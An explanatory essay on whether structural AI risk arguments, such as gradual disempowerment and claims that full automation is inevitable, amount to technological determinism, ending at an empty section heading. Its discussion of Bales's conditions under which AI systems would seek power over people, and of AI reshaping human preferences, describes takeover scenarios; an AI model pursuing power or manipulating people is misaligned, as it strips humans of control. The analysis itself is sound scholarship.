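# Conditional capability assumptions and technological determinism in structural AI risk arguments

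## What structural AI risk arguments claim, and what technological determinism is

Structural AI risk arguments claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could harm people through the way companies, governments and other institutions adapt to it, even if no person or AI system plans the harm. They usually begin with a condition. For instance, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that "if AI labor replaces human labor, then by default" money will stop flowing mainly to workers. Critics call such reasoning technologically determinist because they think it assumes that machines determine the course of history and leave people with nothing to decide. Defenders answer that they are warning about an outcome people can still avert.

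The disagreement is partly about what someone commits to by asserting a sentence like that one. Someone who asserts a conditional claims that its "then" part (the consequent) follows from its "if" part (the antecedent), and can still doubt the antecedent. An engineer can say that the valley will flood if the dam fails, and also believe that the dam is sound. The words "by default" weaken the claim further by restricting it to cases where nobody takes deliberate countermeasures. If a government taxed AI companies heavily and paid the proceeds to households, money would keep reaching people who no longer worked, but that wouldn't make the sentence false. Kulveit and colleagues state this exception shortly afterwards, saying that household purchasing power would decline "without unprecedented changes in redistribution". The sentence is therefore a claim about how an economy behaves once AI has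 replaced labor and nobody intervenes.

### Four steps from capability to lost influence

The sentence about workers' money covers one link in a longer chain. The whole argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do nearly all human work at competitive cost (the capability premise).
2. AI actually takes over that work (displacement).
3. Institutions stop depending on people.
4. People lose influence over those institutions.

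The capability premise sets AI apart from earlier machinery. Looms, washing machines and calculators each took over a narrow task, and people moved into other work. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do. Following the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over that judgment too, leaving displaced workers without more complex jobs to move into. They argue that firms would replace workers because a firm that insisted on human staff would lose ground to one that did not.

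Step three is the least familiar. People keep large institutions working in their interest partly by explicit means, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also benefit from implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because they do useful work themselves. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to people for their work, has stayed near 60% for over a century. The economy has therefore depended mostly on people, both as consumers and as workers. If it stopped needing their work, implicit alignment would weaken, and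 so would the explicit means, since a strike does little to an employer who can run AI systems instead. Kulveit and colleagues concede that implicit alignment is hard to recognize "because we have never seen its absence". That also means nobody has seen this step happen, so the case for it has to rest on theory and partial analogies.

"Gradual disempowerment" is the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing them. A manager who cuts costs and a minister who taxes whatever yields revenue can together cause this without either wanting it. In the milder version of the scenario, people lose influence but stay rich, through share ownership or a basic income, while AI systems make a growing part of the economy's decisions. In the harsher version, people cannot afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems outcompete them for scarce resources.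 Influence lost in one institution also makes the next loss easier, as when a company that has grown rich on AI spends some of the money on changing the law.

### "Can replace" and "does replace"

Kulveit and colleagues use both capability and displacement as antecedents, and the two are easy to confuse. Their sentence about workers' money begins with AI replacing labor, but a few paragraphs later the condition is that machines "become capable of performing the full range of human cognitive tasks". It is nearly true by definition that workers lose their wages if AI replaces them, but the claim that they lose their wages if AI is able to replace them needs a further premise, that firms and governments will use the ability. Anyone who starts from capability needs to argue for that premise. An argument that leaves it out is quite open to a charge of determinism, because the premise is about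 what people do.

People have sometimes had technical abilities that they did not put to practical use. The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, mentions that Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone ran a mill on steam. The political theorist Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, adds that Hero also had a wheeled cart that ran on wooden rails, so he had primitive versions of both basic elements of the railroad. People used the cart only to roll gods onto the stage in plays.

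Hero's engine is a weaker case than it looks, since it could not have done useful work cheaply. Heilbroner points out that a practical steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and that even Watt and Boulton had trouble fitting piston to cylinder. His account of interchangeable parts is a better example. The system appeared first in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, guild traditions were absent and labor was expensive. The American case also shows that whether a technology works "at competitive cost" depends partly on the society, since a machine that saves money where wages are high may lose money where they are low.

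Winner thinks the gap between invention and use has nearly closed in modern societies, where institutions take steps to put discoveries to work. If he is right, what can be done is far more likely to be done now than it was in Alexandria. But the reason would be modern institutions, which people can in principle change.

### Two determinist theses

Technological determinism is, broadly, the doctrine that technology develops by a logic of its own and that its development shapes society. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner took that remark apart and found two propositions in it. One is that technology advances in a fixed sequence. The other is that a given technology imposes certain social relations on the society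 that has it. Stated at full strength, they become the two theses that matter for AI:

- The **inevitability thesis**: a technology will arrive and spread whatever people choose.
- The **outcome thesis**: once a technology exists, it fixes how society turns out.

The steamboat is the classic example in arguments that inventions are inevitable. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether it was bound to follow once the boat and the steam engine existed. Their main evidence was that several people had often made the same invention independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in their *Introductory essay* to a collection on the social shaping of technology, reply that supposed duplicates often turn out to differ in important ways. Heilbroner also relied on simultaneous invention, and added that technology makes few leaps (nobody was experimenting with electricity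 in 1500) and that its general direction seems predictable decades ahead. But he made a milder claim than inevitability. He argued that societies which pursue productive technology must go through its stages in order, and he allowed that some societies do not pursue it at all.

The standard example of the outcome thesis is the stirrup. The historian Lynn White argued that stirrups let a rider strike hard without falling off, which made mounted combat devastating but expensive, because it required horses, armor and long training. He argued that Frankish society became feudal by reorganizing around a landed class of warriors who could afford to fight this way. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that the stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. The effect depended on other conditions, including a decline in European trade that left land as the only reliable source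 of wealth.

A person can hold either thesis without the other. Someone might think the steamboat was inevitable but left nations free to organize themselves as they liked. Someone else might think no kingdom had to adopt the stirrup, but any kingdom that did would develop knights and fiefs.

Heilbroner settled on a "soft determinism" about outcomes. He argued that a technology requires a certain kind of labor force and supervision. Craftsmen at a hand-mill could keep their own hours, for example, whereas factory hands had to be there when the machinery started. Yet the Soviet Union called itself socialist while running an industrial base much like that of old-fashioned capitalism. Heilbroner was willing to predict that the computer would bring more technicians and bureaucrats, but he declined to say whether they would work for a capitalist or a commissar. Structural AI risk arguments need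 a forecast about who holds influence, and he thought technology alone could not support that kind of forecast.

Later writers defined the doctrine differently. For Winner, determinism in its strongest sense consists of two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the most important source of social change. Both hypotheses concern outcomes. Winner noted that very few thinkers had defended them openly.

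The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three accounts of technological determinism. In the normative account, a society lets technical standards such as efficiency replace political judgment. In the unintended-consequences account, inventions have effects that nobody foresaw or controls. In the nomological account, law-like relations connect technological causes to social effects. A review with the same title as the volume Smith edited, *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that Bimber accepted only the nomological account as determinism and found a theory of history meeting its criteria implausible. An AI risk argument in which competition drives institutions to value efficiency above people's interests looks more like his normative account, so by his definitions it is not determinism.

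Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, prefers to keep the wider family together. He goes through its members in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, and his typology, which dates from 2015, runs roughly from weak claims to strong ones:

| Claim | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Technological politics | People build political aims into designs, as planners did with the straight Paris boulevards that helped cavalry reach riots |
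| Technological momentum | Systems gain inertia from sunk costs, as with American cities that spread out around the car |
| Unintended consequences | Societies drift from one unforeseen effect to the next |
| Technological autonomy | Technology is the driving force and people are along for the ride |

Only technological autonomy is close to the inevitability thesis. Under momentum, for example, the initial decision is open but becomes hard to reverse. Dafoe argues that technology creates new options and that military and economic competition pushes societies to take them.

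### How "determinist" became a term of abuse

Dafoe associates autonomy with writers of the 1960s to 1980s, among them Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Winner, who wrote about "technique" or "the Machine" almost as if it were an actor. A later generation of historians and sociologists studied the record in detail and instead found people with competing ideas and interests, and many dead ends. Early bicycle makers, for example, did not know what the bicycle would eventually look like. This approach, social constructivism, came to dominate the field. When Dafoe began a doctorate in a leading department at Cornell, hoping to explain long-run patterns in technology, he was told that this was technological determinism, a straw man that nobody serious defended.

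Part of the objection to technological determinism is about method. Winner thought it impossible to prove that any one thing is the primary cause of a society's shape, because so many things contribute, from climate and religion to markets. In *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, Paragas and Lin list the usual complaints that the doctrine is reductionist, ahistorical and simplistic.

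The political objection makes "determinism" a pejorative term. MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that people who think technology simply changes of its own accord will ask how to adapt to it and not how to shape it, which removes a vital part of life from democratic debate. The sociologist Sally Wyatt goes further in a passage excerpted in STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019), writing that determinism "absolves us from responsibility for the technologies we make and use". Dotson (2015) described the doctrine's "antidemocratic slant" as well recognized in the field. By then, calling someone a determinist meant accusing them of helping to bring about the passivity they described.

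People who talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, now face the accusation too. Dafoe reports the criticism that speaking of AGI as inevitable "deprives citizens of agency". He replies that a naive picture of what is possible does not help people who want to shape history, because it leads them to spend their effort where the pressures against them are strongest. Winner similarly complained in 1977 about scholars who made one point against determinism and then dropped the subject. He thought this left them with a vague list of many causes and no account of how railroads or electrification had changed the way people lived.

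MacKenzie and Wajcman reject one of the two theses more firmly than the other, which makes conditional arguments about AI hard to classify. They consider determinism about outcomes partly right, though an oversimplified answer to a good question. They firmly reject the idea behind the inevitability thesis, that technological change acts on society from outside. Someone who says that if AI replaces human labor, then by default people lose influence has not asserted the inevitability thesis, and may hope to prevent the replacement. But that person may still hold the outcome thesis, believing that after displacement institutions everywhere will turn away from people in much the same way. How close the conditional is to the outcome thesis depends largely on what "by default" means. If any reasonably determined government could keep its institutions tied to its people, the conditional is a modest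 claim about the consequences of neglect. It comes very close to the outcome thesis if competition defeats nearly every countermeasure, because "by default" then allows almost no exceptions.

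## The view that these arguments are conditional warnings

Writers who see structural AI risk arguments as warnings care most about the link between cause and effect. If people learn that companies and governments treat them well largely because these institutions need their work, people can look for another source of leverage over them before that need disappears. A strict determinist would have little reason to publish such a warning, since nobody could act on it.

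The fullest version of the argument is the one that Kulveit and colleagues released in January 2025. It consists of six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way through explicit acts such as voting, and implicitly because the systems rely on human labor and thought.
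3. If the systems come to rely on people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, and drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

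Anyone can check the claims about present-day institutions without forecasting anything about AI. The claims about the future are qualified with "if" or "may". None of the six is a prediction that AI will replace people, so someone who expects AI progress to stall next year could accept all of them.

The claims also assume different levels of AI capability. A company that earns more when people stay on its app longer already has a reason to keep them there, and even a modest improvement in AI would help it do so. This part of the argument doesn't require anyone to lose a job. The claims about institutions no longer relying on people require far more capable AI.

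### What ties institutions to people

People matter in the economy because they earn and spend, and in culture because stories, customs and ideologies have so far needed people to invent them, pass them on and live by them. A way of life that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this check would weaken if AI systems wrote much of what people read, kept them company and increasingly exchanged ideas with one another.

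States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Critics say the same of rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. A government funded this way by AI might also use AI to influence what its citizens believe and do, which would make it harder for them to organize against it.

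In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed the claim that people could lose their influence even if researchers solved the alignment problem, meaning that AI systems faithfully did what their operators wanted. A company's obedient AI would still be cheaper than its staff, and the company would still want to cut costs.

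Kulveit later gave a reason to doubt that voting and shopping could make up for lost dependence. In his essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026), he compares people living among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old living with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. She is also likely to pick up their religion and feelings about their country. If AI systems could shape adults' preferences as easily, people might keep their votes and money without using either in their own interest. Kulveit suggests that the law might have to protect human minds from some kinds of interference, as it already protects children.

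### Why fixing one institution may not be enough

Suppose a government responds to falling wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a basic income. Households would have money again, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a repair shifts the burden from the economy to the state. People would rely on the government alone for income, at a time when employers no longer need their work and the government no longer needs their taxes. Whether the payments continue would depend on whether people can still influence the state by other means.

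AI companies would be trying to influence the state too. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes how economic power, culture and politics could reinforce one another. In an example from its lay summary, people might try to use state power and cultural attitudes to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to turn states and culture in favor of replacement. If the companies succeed, they have more money to spend on further influence.

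Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that if people lived entirely on a basic income, they could get ahead economically only by persuading the government to give their group more, and many would feel forced to become something like full-time activists. He also imagines people arguing that the resources that support one human could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem more sympathetic and morally superior, so that keeping "legacy" humans would start to look irresponsible.

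Owning shares in AI companies wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Kulveit points out in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that ownership is often a row in a database run by a state or a corporation, and that enforcing it ultimately depends on the state's monopoly on violence. A shareholder who does no work therefore still needs a state willing to defend their ownership.

Kulveit made a similar point about armies in an online discussion in October 2025. Another participant argued that labor was the wrong thing to worry about, because the powerful had treated ordinary people badly for most of history despite needing their work, and began to treat them better only when firearms made mass armies worthwhile. Kulveit replied that people can to some extent turn one form of power into another. For example, a state that doesn't live on taxes can hire mercenaries. He added that modern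 armies could already put down much larger unrest if they had the will, and that economic power and culture help restrain them.

The burden-shifting argument limits the exception implied by the words "by default". If redistribution were easy, the exception for it would remove most of the warning's force. Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution is hard to sustain because the institution responsible for it is losing its own reasons to care about people.

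This answer depends on timing. If AI took over offices and factories decades before it could run a tax authority or a police force, the state would still need people in the meantime and might carry the burden well. People could also use that time to write stronger protections into law. The argument is strongest if the economy, culture and the state all stop needing people at about the same time, which is why the sixth claim refers to systems drifting together. A technology that could do nearly all human work might well have that effect, though one that advanced unevenly might not.

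### Conditional sentences and flat predictions

The six claims are careful about conditions, but the authors' wording elsewhere varies. These examples come from the January paper and from the abstract and lay summary of *Position*:

| Wording | Where | What the authors commit to |
|---|---|---|
| "If AI labor replaces human labor, then by default" money stops flowing mainly to workers | January paper, on the economy | The effect, if replacement happens and nobody intervenes |
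| "As AI increasingly replaces human labor and cognition", it "can weaken" human control | Abstract | Replacement is happening, and the effect is possible |
| "Once this human participation gets displaced", institutions' incentives "will be untethered" from human flourishing | Lay summary | Displacement will come, and so will the effect |
| "Decision-makers at all levels will soon face pressures to reduce human involvement" | Lay summary | The pressures will come soon |
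| "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not" | Lay summary | Resisters will lose |

Unlike "if", the word "once" normally implies that the event it introduces will happen. The abstract, written for specialists, is full of "can", "may" and "could", while the lay summary uses "will" much more often. Even in the lay summary, though, the authors call disempowerment a "substantial risk" and say only that it could plausibly lead to human extinction. They may have left out conditions simply to save space, but a reader who knows the argument only from the lay summary has some reason to think it is a prediction.

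The sentence about resisters is the most determinist of the five, but it may mean only that anyone who resists alone will lose, as a firm that refused to use child labor could once lose business to firms that used it. A law that binds all the rivals removes this disadvantage, so on this reading the sentence gives a reason to act together.

On the stronger reading, resistance fails at every level, so states that restrain AI lose to states that don't, and no agreement among them lasts. That would be close to the claim that AI will replace people whatever they choose.

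The next part of the lay summary favors the weaker reading. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." If they thought every kind of resistance was bound to fail, they would have answered no. They mention pressure on decision-makers at all levels and give serious reasons to expect coordination to be difficult, but they do not claim that it is impossible.

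On either reading, the sentence is a forecast about how firms and governments will behave. It supplies the premise that links capability to displacement. The argument is therefore only partly conditional, because it includes the assertion that competition will lead from one to the other.

### Small steps and near-total replacement

Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with stories in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable and seizes power. They think people could lose control permanently "without necessarily any acute jumps in capabilities". Their scenario is less demanding than a takeover in one respect, because it requires neither a sudden breakthrough nor an AI that schemes against its makers.

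The argument still requires AI to end up doing nearly everything. According to the lay summary of *Position*, the main cause of lost influence will be competitive machine alternatives "in almost all societal functions", including decision-making, art and even companionship. Incremental progress could get that far. But if progress stopped after machines had taken over half of all tasks, firms would still need people for the other half and governments could still tax their wages. Implicit alignment would be weaker than it is now but far from gone. When *Position* says that even incremental progress poses a substantial risk of "eventual" disempowerment, it assumes that progress will continue well beyond that point.

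A chart in the January paper, based on a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, likewise assumes that the share of tasks AI has not automated falls to zero. This assumption is acceptable for illustrating a conditional, but the chart is not evidence that automation will go that far, and a hurried reader could easily take it for a forecast.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, suggests that some of the harm could begin earlier. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. Such teams might do better than people working without AI, but their work might also express different values. If so, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values while people were still doing part of it.

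This lowers the level of AI capability that the argument must assume, but mainly for its claims about culture. The humans in a human-AI team still earn wages and pay taxes, so their employer and their government still depend on them. Losing that dependence matters most for the economy and the state, and it requires AI that can work without human teammates.

The ICML version states the capability premise no more openly than the January paper. Its abstract refers to incremental advances and to AI that "increasingly" replaces people, but doesn't specify how much replacement the argument requires. The lay summary states that replacement must be nearly total, but includes no argument that AI will reach that point.

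Later work by Duvenaud and Kulveit is more explicit that it concerns a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Duvenaud organized a workshop on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", according to Forethought's *Politics and power post-automation*. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* places gradual disempowerment "in a post-AGI world". Kulveit put the condition in the title of his essay on economics.

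But "post-AGI" refers to the period the argument covers, without predicting that it will come. In his essay, Kulveit criticizes economists for treating AGI as one more technology that changes a few numbers in their models. He thinks their models often depend on assumptions so basic that nobody writes them down. For example, economists normally assume that consumers are people and that firms' profits matter because they eventually reach human owners and workers. If AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending would probably count as consumption too. A model that left out this spending could show a growing economy without showing that people had little part in it.

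When a reader asked for examples, Kulveit named *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* by Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest economic effects from AI over ten years, and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He put the chance that their central assumptions hold "on the default trajectory" at roughly one in a thousand for Acemoglu and one in a hundred for Trammell. Each economist relies on several assumptions, any of which might fail, so these figures are not estimates of the capability premise itself. It would still be odd to give Acemoglu's assumptions one chance in a thousand while taking seriously the possibility that AI will automate only a small part of the economy, so although Kulveit's argument is conditional, he seems very confident that its condition will be met.

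Some sympathetic readers have gone further than Kulveit and colleagues. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the "baseline scenario" as AI becomes AGI and then superintelligence, if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. He thinks people would probably not survive it for long. He states the capability premise more openly than they do, and his version of the argument is mostly a forecast rather than a conditional.

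### Evidence that the authors reject inevitability

Someone can be confident that AI will become very capable and still think that people can choose what happens next. Kulveit and colleagues say that intervention is currently possible, and they devote a section of their paper to countermeasures. These include measuring AI's influence, limiting it through regulation and taxes, strengthening democratic institutions, and researching how to keep a whole civilization aligned with its people. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* reports a similar list from Duvenaud and adds in its own words that the outcome "isn't inevitable".

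Few of these measures would prevent the first step of the argument, in which AI becomes able to do nearly all human work. Regulation might stop firms and governments from using AI to replace people even though they could, and better democratic institutions might preserve people's influence after AI had replaced them. The proposals thus fit Kulveit's later estimates. They assume that people can change displacement and its consequences, and seem to assume that capability is much harder to change.

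They are also pessimistic about the measures they propose. In the lay summary of *Position* they emphasize that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", and they think the process could become effectively irreversible. Someone can consistently believe that people have a choice now, do not yet know how to use it, and will eventually lose it. In Dafoe's typology, this view is closer to technological momentum than to technological autonomy.

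Kulveit attacked determinism directly in October 2025, after the company Mechanize argued in an essay that full automation will come whatever people choose. He called this position "complete technological determinism" and objected that it "completely denies agency". He thought it also ruled out the possibility that agency at larger scales could change. He granted that humanity isn't currently very good at acting together, but he saw a trend toward more intentional action and thought that a civilization capable of it could choose which technologies to develop.

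In practice, Kulveit expected a race between people building technology for coordination and people working to make human labor worthless. Another participant replied that the first group had almost no chance of winning. That reply is compatible with Kulveit's objection to determinism, because people can have a choice and still be very likely to choose badly. His objection shows that he rejects the inevitability thesis, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely he thinks people are to avoid the outcome.

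### Two related conditional arguments

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make an argument similar to that of Kulveit and colleagues in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays that compares AGI to oil. Rulers who can live on oil revenue have less reason to educate their citizens or keep them healthy, and Drago and Laine think that powerful people who can use AGI to get their work done would have less reason to invest in anyone. They pay more attention to the incentives of the powerful than Kulveit and colleagues do, who describe institutions drifting without anyone intending it.

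The series includes a revised version of an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Its main conclusion is that labor-replacing AI will make human effort less important relative to other factors of production. Society would then have less incentive to care about people, while those who already held power would become more effective and harder to dislodge. A later note corrects two common misreadings. "Capital" in the essay includes factories and data centers as well as money, and the essay's main concern is humanity's overall position and whether social change would still be possible, rather than inequality between people.

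This conclusion is conditional even though it contains no "if". It applies only to "labor-replacing AI", since AI that never replaced labor wouldn't have the effect. "By default" in the title adds an exception for countermeasures. The conditions in such arguments are often in phrases like these, where a critic looking for the word "if" will miss them.

Drago and Laine propose averting AI catastrophes without concentrating power, spreading AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and making institutions more democratic. Spreading AI that helps workers is meant to prevent displacement, and Drago's rebuttal to Mechanize is further evidence that he considers displacement avoidable. More democratic institutions are meant to protect people if displacement happens anyway.

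The philosopher Adam Bales is more open about his starting assumption than any of these writers. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* discusses scenarios in which AI systems actively seize power, so its argument is not a structural AI risk argument, but it has the same conditional form. Bales says he will mostly assume that AI systems seek and acquire substantial power, and then asks whether people would lose power as a result. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk. He examines the conditional anyway, hoping to learn more about the risk and how to reduce it.

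Bales argues that AI could gain power without people losing it. "Power over" someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, and if an AI has illegitimate power over people, they have lost power by definition. "Power to" is the capacity to do many things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and also leave patients able to do more. The usual argument that AI will seek power is about "power to", since money and technology are useful for almost any goal. Showing that people would lose power requires a further argument.

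He then distinguishes three kinds of loss. AI could dominate people by exercising illegitimate power over them, incapacitate them by taking away what they need to build good lives, or disenfranchise them by leaving them without influence over civilization. Disenfranchisement is closest to gradual disempowerment, and it can leave people comfortable. In one of his examples, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and flourishes there while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy.

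All of this rests on empirical claims, and Bales lists ten of the most important. Some AI systems would need goals that extend over long periods and large scales, for instance, and people would need to lack enough control over those goals. He adds two less obvious conditions for AI to seek power over people:

- AI must be strong enough to control people but still have something to gain from their labor or to fear from their resistance. Bales calls this the Goldilocks zone.
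- Force must work better than trade. Nations often trade for one another's goods because war is costly even for the winner, and AI systems might have the same reason to prefer trade.

Bales doesn't think all ten claims have to be true for people to lose power on a large scale, or that their truth would guarantee that loss. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if the assumptions of writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky hold, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

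The Goldilocks zone shows that human labor matters differently in the two kinds of argument. An AI that can do all its own work has no reason to force people to work for it, so the capability premise removes one motive for domination. The same premise makes gradual disempowerment possible, because companies and states with such AI do not need to keep people's support. Bales makes a similar point, noting that if people were of no value to AI systems, the systems would have one less incentive to avoid harming them.

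Bales also allows for a structural version of his argument, in which many AI systems with modest goals together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any system aiming to. He sets it aside because modeling it would take a separate paper. Kulveit and colleagues explore something close to it. Their scenario could help bring about the takeover that Bales discusses, since one of his ten claims is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems. In an online reply to a reader, someone who appears to be Kulveit or a colleague conceded that their paper says little about how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover, and added that the process is interesting in good part because it makes a takeover more likely.

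## The view that full automation will come whatever anyone chooses

Kulveit aimed his complaint about technological determinism at *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025). They openly claim that AI systems able to replace workers completely will "inevitably be created", because these systems will be far more useful than tools that only assist people. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten this change or wait for someone else to bring it about.

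The three men published the essay in October on the website of Mechanize, a company they founded to automate work. Mechanize makes simulated workplaces in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can practice doing people's jobs. When the founders announced the company that April in *Mechanize, Inc*, they estimated the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, roughly what the world's workers earn. The October essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The founders therefore benefit if talented people believe refusing to work on automation is pointless. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

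Their most detailed critic, Drago, also has a commercial interest. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users, and co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*. His *Technocalvinism* answers the essay section by section. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved and who will be damned. Drago thinks the essay similarly treats technology as preordained, and so excuses the people who build it.

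Barnett and colleagues leave a little room for choice. They hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have fixed the course of civilization "to a first approximation", and they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning some technologies and favoring others, but the water will still reach the valley floor. On this view, people can affect when a technology arrives but not whether it does. Barnett and colleagues also partly accept the outcome thesis, since they claim that certain "technological and social structures must emerge at given developmental stages" whatever a society's culture.

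### Inventions that several people made at once

The essay pictures technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover this tree rather than design it, because inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to make the world's aluminum. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

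Hall and Héroult both made aluminum by dissolving aluminum oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. MacKenzie and Wajcman object that supposed duplicate inventions often differ in important ways, but that is hard to argue in this case.

Drago agrees that once one invention makes another possible, many people are likely to notice, but he denies that this fixes the order in which inventions arrive. A society can build bigger shields without first building bigger arrows, and programmers could in principle develop new defenses against cyberattacks before anyone develops the attacks. Deliberately changing the order in this way is known as differential technological development.

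Simultaneous invention shows that the world did not need a particular inventor. Without Hall, people would still have had cheap aluminum. But Hall and Héroult were both trying to make it, and nobody was trying to stop them. Their case is good evidence that one person's refusal to invent something changes little, but poor evidence about what happens when a whole society, or every society, refuses. It supports telling an engineer that staying away from Mechanize won't prevent automation, but it doesn't show that full automation will come whatever anyone chooses.

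Even the first point is a problem for Mechanize, whose founders want to speed up automation because they expect it to bring medical cures and longer lives. If rivals would soon build the same systems anyway, Mechanize can bring those benefits forward only a little. It can bring them forward a lot only if the decisions of one small company matter a good deal, at least for timing.

Drago also complains that people who thought their cause inevitable would not need to work for it. He compares them to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to help start one. The complaint is a little unfair, because someone can be sure that something will happen and still want it to happen sooner.

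The essay's example from AI is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA that enough computing power for such a model first became available around 2020. Drago describes the industry's history as a series of decisions that did not follow from the pursuit of profit. Google published the research behind the transformer, the design modern language models use. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return, and most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. The two-year gap between the chips and GPT-4 is compatible with his account, because it begins only once the chips exist. It doesn't show how long it would have taken to find a good way to use them if Google and OpenAI had decided differently.

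### Societies that developed apart

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilization that had been separate from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish irrigated their fields, laid out cities on grids and traded with currency. Both had a monarch, hereditary nobles, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues add that civilizations far apart in space and time developed metallurgy, writing and the wheel. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies facing the same problem end up finding it.

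Drago thinks the wheel is a counterexample. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but didn't use them to move goods. The Maya built wide, raised roads, one more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians say this was because the region had no suitable animals to pull them. Drago isn't persuaded, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

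Even if the historians are right, their explanation only partly supports the inevitability thesis. It would mean that incentives decide whether people adopt a technology, as Barnett and colleagues believe, but also that incentives vary from place to place. Although no law can create a draft animal, laws can make a machine more or less profitable by changing taxes, wages or liability for accidents. The toys, like Hero of Alexandria's cart, also show that people can have a device and leave it in a minor role.

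Drago's reply also gives examples of delay. The Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders forgot how to make Roman concrete for almost two thousand years. These cases count against the claim that good inventions spread quickly and stay in use, but not against the weaker claim that they spread eventually. Drago calls that fallback unfalsifiable, because any technology missing today may still turn up later.

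A thesis about rough similarity over thousands of years is also of little use for predicting the next few decades. The Aztecs and the Spanish had a lot in common, but only the Spanish had ships that could cross an ocean, and this difference mattered enormously when they met. Similar inventions can have very different effects, too. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but casting type for thousands of characters was laborious. Printing brought change far more quickly in Europe, where printers had only a few dozen letters to cast.

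### Bans on technologies with large advantages

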